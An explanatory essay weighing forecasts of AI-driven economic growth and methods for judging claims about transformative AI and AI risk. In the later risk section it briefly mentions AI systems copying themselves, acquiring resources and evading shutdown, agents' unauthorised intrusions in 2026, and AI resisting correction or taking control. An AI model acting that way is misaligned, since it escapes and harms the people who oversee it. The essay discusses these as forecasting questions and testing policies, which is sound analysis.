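### Fast machines and slow people

Jones and Tonetti's full simulations let machines take over research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

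Like Roodman's curve, the second simulation must stop being accurate before it reaches infinity. Its growth overcomes the limits set by weak links only if machines can eventually do every task, or come ever closer to doing so. If people must always do some essential share of the work, even 3 per cent, growth eventually slows towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

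These results depend on the low elasticity and the assumed speed of automation, and critics dispute both that speed and the model's structure. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over work much sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers can grow through investment, and it treats ideas for improving AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent a feedback loop specific to AI.

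Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Some economists have built related models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough.

Coey's point about incentives seems right for bottlenecks that research can remove, but it applies less well to those that laws and institutions create. The Gradient points out that housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up over a third of American output, and that regulation and complicated physical work hold all of them back. Drivers on the London Underground earn nearly twice the national median, although machines that could at least partly replace them have existed for decades.

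In his later essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones, who co-wrote both models, says he thinks faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses his essay to argue that AI can improve very rapidly and still add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

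### Estimates for the next decade

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He put AI's contribution to productivity growth at less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. His method multiplies the share of work that AI will profitably take over by the average saving on that work:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7% in total over ten years

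Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he assumes that AI will take over a small share of work. If AI instead took over 20 per cent of work and saved 30 per cent on it, the same method would give 6 per cent over the decade, or about 0.6 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs, arrived at 0.7 points a year. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists two higher estimates from 2023: 1.5 extra points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

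The highest of these estimates would more than double America's usual growth in output per head. All four date from 2023 or 2024, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a person hours. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work AI will affect may therefore be far too low, though better agents don't necessarily cut costs by more.

### If output can buy workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every job. A country today can invest in more factories, but it can't quickly create more adults to work in them. If it could build AI workers as it builds factories, it could spend part of its output on more workers, who would produce more output.

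In their simplest model, technology doesn't improve at all. Growth still exceeds 30 per cent a year if the cost of an AI worker is no more than

c = s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At an ordinary investment rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, at 2023 prices, this would pay for enough computing to match a human brain, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it performs ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Computing gets cheaper every year, which helps their case, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

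Growth would be faster still if AI workers also did research. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth would then accelerate as long as a 1 per cent increase in all the inputs that investment can buy raised output by more than about 0.68 per cent. Growth could therefore accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, were hard to expand. They also think such inputs are a long way from limiting growth, since towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's habitable land.

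Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation and slow automation more serious obstacles, but doubt that either would prevent explosive growth. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

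Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones and Tonetti less than these forecasts suggest. Both pairs have models in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. They differ over how long some tasks will still need humans, and how much those tasks will hold back the rest in the meantime. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. These are different quantities, so the cited estimates don't refute the 0.3 figure.

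Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI development and the whole economy affect each other. Investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode that criticises the model, GATE's default settings produce world economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027.

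The results of Epoch AI's GATE model depend heavily on two assumptions. The first, as *Announcing GATE* explains, is that software alone can perfectly replace people in every task, including those that would really require a robot. The second is that an ideal planner chooses whatever investment would be best for consumers in the long run. By default, this planner immediately invests 20 per cent of world output in AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the model's ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had promised in total.

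Epoch AI calls some of the model's results unrealistic. But after experimenting with the model, its researchers came to think that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than they had expected. This is moderate evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one particular setting. However, changing the settings can't test an assumption that all the versions share, such as the assumption that software can repair a roof.

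### More code, few extra downloads

So far, AI is spreading through American business at a moderate pace. The share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Individual workers may have adopted AI more than their employers have. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

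AI should help most with programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer and two colleagues found that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

This is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind each release. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and approving it, which people still have to do. The flat downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since more software is worth little if nobody wants it.

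Profits show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey shows no sign of a sudden payoff, though AI may still be useful to these companies, because competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers.

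The clearest sign of AI's effect on the job market is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. A hiring slump with other causes could explain some of this gap. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect on growth would depend on what these people did instead. In the earlier example, automation doubled output when displaced workers stayed idle and quadrupled it when they found other work.

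### Has AI revenue levelled off?

Hanson claims on Overcoming Bias that AI companies' revenue from customers has plateaued far below the level needed to justify what they spend. He gives no figures, and the available ones contradict his claim of a plateau. At the end of 2025, three leading AI companies had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's alone was above $65 billion, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Together, these two figures are more than three times the earlier total for all three companies.

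In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue figure near $70 billion. Revenue may have stalled between these reports and November, when Hanson wrote, but a pause of a few weeks would be too short to call a plateau.

The second half of his claim is harder to dismiss, because revenue can grow very fast and still fall short of what investors need. Revenue also doesn't measure what AI adds to the economy. If a company replaces a contractor with an AI system that does the same work for the same price, AI revenue rises but the company produces nothing more.

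### Slow diffusion and sudden payoffs

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adapt much more slowly than technology improves. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

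AI is easier to start using than electricity was, since a firm doesn't have to install anything. But the slow part of electrification was reorganising companies, and giving every employee a chatbot doesn't reorganise a company.

On the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith questions whether smooth gains in AI capability should lead to smooth growth. He argues that a technology usually contributes little until it becomes useful enough to adopt. Productivity then rises very quickly, but briefly, wherever people adopt it. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and describes each invention as creating "a whole bunch of little local Singularities".

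Smith and the sceptics both appeal to electrification, and both can be right. A single factory could improve rapidly once its owner converted it, while the whole country took decades because factories converted at different times. AI's effect on growth depends largely on how close together the thresholds fall. Suppose every industry doubles its output once, in a short burst. If the bursts are spread over 60 years, they add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, compared with about 7 if they all come within ten years.

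AI could cross many thresholds at about the same time because the same model can work in many industries. A general improvement in reliability might make AI worth using in law, accounting and customer service at once. But industries differ in how much harm a mistake does and how much regulators will allow, which would spread the bursts out over time.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP, the standard measure of output, may also miss much of what AI changes. A common complaint is that it leaves out free services such as Wikipedia. This seems to be a small problem so far, since Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

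The economist Philip Trammell has a deeper objection. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending:

g = (s₁ × g₁) + (s₂ × g₂) + …

Suppose that people spend all their money on food, and the quantity of food grows by 10 per cent a year. Measured growth is 10 per cent. Then somebody invents the string quartet. People like it so much that they soon spend half their money on concerts, but the number of concerts grows by only 2 per cent a year. Measured growth falls to

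(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 6%

An invention can make people better off even if growth slows after it. If AI invents things that people value highly but can't quickly make more of, it could make the world much richer without explosive growth in GDP. GDP could also grow explosively without making people much richer, if AI produces enormous quantities of things they already have enough of.

Trammell accepts that GDP works well for comparing rich countries with poor ones, or one century with another, but he doesn't think it is a good way to compare possible futures. Given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. His example shows that the slower-growing future can be better, but not how often it will be.

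Statisticians also have trouble measuring today's AI economy. Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It thinks the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

AI could be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, because damaging a single link can be enough to break a chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software might add just 2 per cent to output and still let a criminal bring down the financial system.

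## How should a claim about transformative AI be judged?

Two well-informed people can agree about how capable AI will become and still give estimates of its danger that differ more than a hundredfold. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

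### Twenty-two people who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

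The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or less than $1 trillion of yearly output, for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.1% | 25% |
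| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outdoes human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

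The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, and each could summarise the other's best arguments well. Yet their views hardly moved. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

This was the institute's second attempt. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed such risks for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't often change their minds outright either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*,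 about 34 per cent of participants reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so these medians don't show what experts in general believe. The forecasts also predate reasoning models and most of the evidence about AI agents. The study is more useful for showing where disagreements about AI can remain when both sides know the arguments.

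### What would change their minds?

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The best crux for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

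A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 per cent. A negative answer would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25 to about 23 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are related evidence, but a positive answer requires all three abilities.

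These expected changes are small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore think there is at most a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%.

Neither group's median estimate would change much if AI raised American growth above 4 per cent a year or wrote academic articles and popular apps by itself, both much-discussed possibilities. Even growth above 15 per cent would leave the groups about as far apart as before, with the sceptics at 0.5 per cent and the concerned participants at 26 per cent.

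Deeper assumptions seem to matter more. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Temperament may matter too. Fisher and Severini note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has attributed his own worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed".

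### State the outcome, then split the claim

Small changes in wording can greatly change a forecast. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60 per cent of humanity, the median sceptic's estimate rose tenfold, while the median concerned participant's rose by about 30 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the two groups nearly agreed. A claim that AI "will be catastrophic" therefore needs a defined outcome and a date before anyone can judge it.

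*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions, facts, causes and values. An exact outcome deals with the definitions, and whether the outcome would be good or bad can wait. The remaining claim has three parts:

1. AI reaches a certain level of capability by a certain date.
2. AI speeds up its own progress by some amount, which affects that date.
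3. That capability leads to the outcome, a step we can call conversion.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that someone sees a one-in-three chance that AI will greatly speed up its own progress. They put the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2040 at 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The overall chance is

(1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.7

If they think such AI would have a 0.15 chance of producing the outcome by the same date, the whole claim has a probability of 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.11. The next table shows what happens when new evidence changes one number:

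| Evidence | Capability | Conversion | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| AI models do very well on new tests | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Capability turns out to convert easily | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Even test results that made the capability certain couldn't raise this person's estimate above 0.15. But evidence against the capability could still refute the claim, because the outcome requires the capability too.

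If we divide each group's final estimate of the chance of catastrophe by its estimate of the chance of very capable AI, the implied chance that such AI leads to catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned participants. On this rough calculation, which combines medians from separate questions, nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after very capable AI arrives. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

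Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. Time horizons and benchmark scores are evidence about capability if the tests resemble the work in question. METR's study of Anthropic is evidence about the pace of progress. Evidence about conversion has to come from places where AI is put to use, such as companies that adopt it, laboratories that work with it and attempts to persuade people with it. Human dominance of other species is also evidence about conversion, but not very strong evidence if much of that dominance came from culture.

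### When the parts depend on each other

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.15 is correct only if 0.15 is the chance of conversion given that capable AI arrives by 2040. That chance may depend on how it arrives. Suppose, in the same invented example, that conversion has a chance of 0.25 if AI has greatly sped up its own progress, because people have less time to prepare, and 0.075 otherwise. The overall probability is unchanged:

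(1/3 × 0.9 × 0.25) + (2/3 × 0.6 × 0.075) = 0.105

If researchers establish that AI is speeding up its own progress this much, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. Someone who had kept conversion fixed at 0.15 would raise the probability only to about 0.14. Faster progress could also make conversion less likely, since a frightening burst of it might lead governments to impose controls they would otherwise have put off.

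Splitting a claim into many steps can also mislead. Six steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a joint probability of about 26 per cent, so a critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. When the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, the concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. One check is to split up the opposite outcome in equal detail. If survival and extinction both come out at 26 per cent, something is wrong with the steps, because the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent.

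### Three claims about AI

Claims that people often group together as "transformative AI" can need very different things:

| Claim | How capable AI must be | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 30% in some year by the end of 2035 | Able to do nearly all work, including physical work | Robots, chips, energy, investment and permission to use them |
| Humans lose control of their future to AI and can't regain it | Perhaps human level if people hand over authority, far higher if they resist | Access, many copies, aims that conflict with ours and weak safeguards |
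| An attacker uses AI to kill more than a million people | As good as a specialist in one or two dangerous fields | A willing attacker, materials, practical skill and weak defences |

The growth claim is the most demanding of the three. Growth above 30 per cent by 2035 would also count as growth above 15 per cent before 2070, so it can't be the more likely of the two. In 2023 the median sceptic gave growth above 15 per cent before 2070 a 2 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 43 per cent, so neither could consistently have given the 30 per cent claim a higher chance than that.

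The deadline is a large part of the difficulty, because weak links hold back growth until machines can do almost everything. Suppose, using invented figures, that robots now do a thousandth as much physical work as people, and must do as much as people before growth becomes explosive. The amount of work robots do would have to double about ten times in nine years, or once every 11 months. Evidence that factories could double their output of useful robots every year would therefore support the claim much more than evidence that AI can finish month-long software projects, which would support only part of it.

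An AI system could gain power over governments or armies while the economy grew at 3 per cent, so loss of control doesn't require unusual growth. A claim about loss of control still needs an exact definition. The institute asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that not every participant would necessarily consider this bad. People might hand over power willingly and be pleased with the result.

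Four questions did much to divide the groups on catastrophe:

- How soon will AI be far more capable than humans in every relevant field?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will killing everyone remain difficult even for very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

Only the first is mainly about capability. Someone who wants to know whether people will lose control should therefore watch which decisions AI systems make without review and whether they resist correction, as well as how they score on tests.

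Severe misuse probably needs the least intelligence. An attacker supplies the motive, so the AI system doesn't need goals of its own. It also doesn't need to discover anything new if it can teach the attacker what specialists already know. The number of potential attackers matters a great deal. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

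1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%

If AI made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the figure would be about 10 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a tool can be dangerous even if nearly every attacker who uses it fails. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 language models. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but it provides little evidence about later ones or about trained attackers.

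The possibility of misuse also affected the two groups' forecasts differently. If a technology capable of causing human extinction seemed likely to emerge, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would be 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent otherwise. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 25 per cent either way. Many sceptics found it easier to imagine people using a new weapon than an AI system turning against everyone.

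### Who has the burden of proof?

People often reply that forecasts of transformative AI are too wild to believe without extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says he thinks this reaction usually means that some simple way of looking at the claim makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that her startup will become the next Google, but almost no startups do. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the set of past cases, here earlier startups, that gives a claim its starting probability.

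How much evidence a forecast needs depends heavily on the reference class used to judge it. One possible class is all the centuries in humanity's past and future. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that any particular one is the most important is at most one in 1,000.

Another possibility is to count the years that people have spent trying to build general AI. In the simplest version of this approach, after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

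m / (n + m + 1)

If the attempt began in 1956 and 70 years have passed, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. After 1,000 years of failure, it would be only 1 per cent. AI research is therefore young enough that the problem could still be fairly easy. But the formula assumes an even chance of success in the first year, which is far too generous. A more careful version from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped to run, put the chance at 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100.

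We can measure the burden of proof with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach an even chance, a forecaster who starts at 13 per cent needs evidence about seven times as likely if the claim is true, and one who starts at one in 1,000 needs evidence about 1,000 times as likely.

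Karnofsky thinks the evidence justifies roughly an even chance of transformative AI by 2060. He defines it as AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He accepts that steady economic growth is a reason for doubt, especially about forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He gives less weight to the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. Expectations of human-level AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but the excitement of the early 1980s was more about narrow commercial programs.

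His case is stronger for the claim that general AI will be built than for claims about its effects. The history of AI research is a sensible reference class for whether researchers will build general AI, but it contains no examples of what general AI does once it exists. For explosive growth or human extinction, the relevant history is that people have invented many powerful technologies and neither has happened. A forecaster can reasonably accept a light burden of proof for the arrival of general AI and still demand much more evidence that it would cause either outcome.

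Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* disagreed about what this implies. One suggested that the concerned participants relied on long theoretical arguments because they were predicting a break with the past, while the sceptics could point out that no such break had ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He thought the arguments' failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a very bad sign.

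The second reader is right that a case isn't stronger because it is hard to make. But the superforecasters had earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and they had badly underestimated progress in AI. Their doubts deserve some weight, though less than they would on a question about next year's election.

The burden of proof also depends on how confident a claim is. Fisher and Severini place a heavier burden on people who consider an AI transformation inevitable, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, than on those who consider it likely, such as Bostrom. The same standard should apply to confident denials. One sceptic in the institute's study initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion, but a short history without catastrophes can't support a number that low.

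### Should the stakes decide?

Even someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely might prepare mainly for that possibility, because so much would depend on it. Vinding, who thinks progress will be gradual, replies that gradual change could also have terrible and permanent results. People may also be better able to influence a slower process, because they have more time and can predict the effects of their actions more easily.

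A simple formula brings these points together. The value of preparing for a scenario is roughly

probability × stakes × chance that the preparation helps

High stakes alone don't determine which scenario is better to prepare for. As an invented example, suppose an intelligence explosion has a probability of 0.2, stakes of 10 and a 1 per cent chance that extra effort makes the difference, while gradual change has a probability of 0.8, stakes of 3 and a 2 per cent chance. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.02 for the explosion and 0.048 for gradual change, so preparing for gradual change is better. If the stakes of an explosion were 30 instead, its result would be 0.06, and preparing for it would be better.

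However, timing is a reason to start with the work that can't wait, even if it addresses the less likely scenario. People can do some of the preparation later, when they know more, if progress is gradual, but they may have only a few years if it is sudden.

Vinding also warns that priorities can distort beliefs. People who spend their time preparing for one scenario may come to think it is more likely than the evidence suggests, or forget the alternative. It helps to write down how likely a scenario is before considering what to do about it.

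People who disagree about probability don't always disagree about what to do. Several sceptics in the institute's study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. That is plausible for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it can't hold for every policy, because one that requires great sacrifice might be worthwhile at 25 per cent and not at 1.

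### Policies that could work under either view

Independent testing for dangerous abilities is one such precaution. It would help warn people if AI became dangerous quickly, and many reassuring results over a long period would be a reason to relax. Both groups in the institute's study expected to learn something from tests of whether AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Limits on what AI systems can access also make sense under both views, since they reduce ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate misbehaviour.

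The study is a poor guide to which policies would reduce the risk, because participants seem to have treated each event partly as a sign of what else would be happening in the world. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9 per cent if a six-month pause in AI development took place, and about 22 per cent if it didn't. A pause might go with a lower risk because it would show that governments were taking the danger seriously, even if the six months achieved little.

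Hanson proposes that governments make AI companies carry liability insurance for disasters, with cover of around $100 billion per event. Governments wouldn't have to decide which forecast is right, because insurers would price the risk. Premiums would be small and development would continue unless insurers thought the risk was high, in which case their premiums would force companies to slow down or stop.

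Insurers would have a strong reason to estimate the risk carefully and to inspect the companies they covered. But they have no record of AI disasters to base prices on, and the limit on cover would weaken their incentive to account for the worst cases. If an insurer estimated a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion claim, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year. A company with tens of billions in revenue could pay that and keep operating. The price would be no higher if the 1 per cent were the chance of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim and the insurer's liability would in any case be limited to $100 billion.
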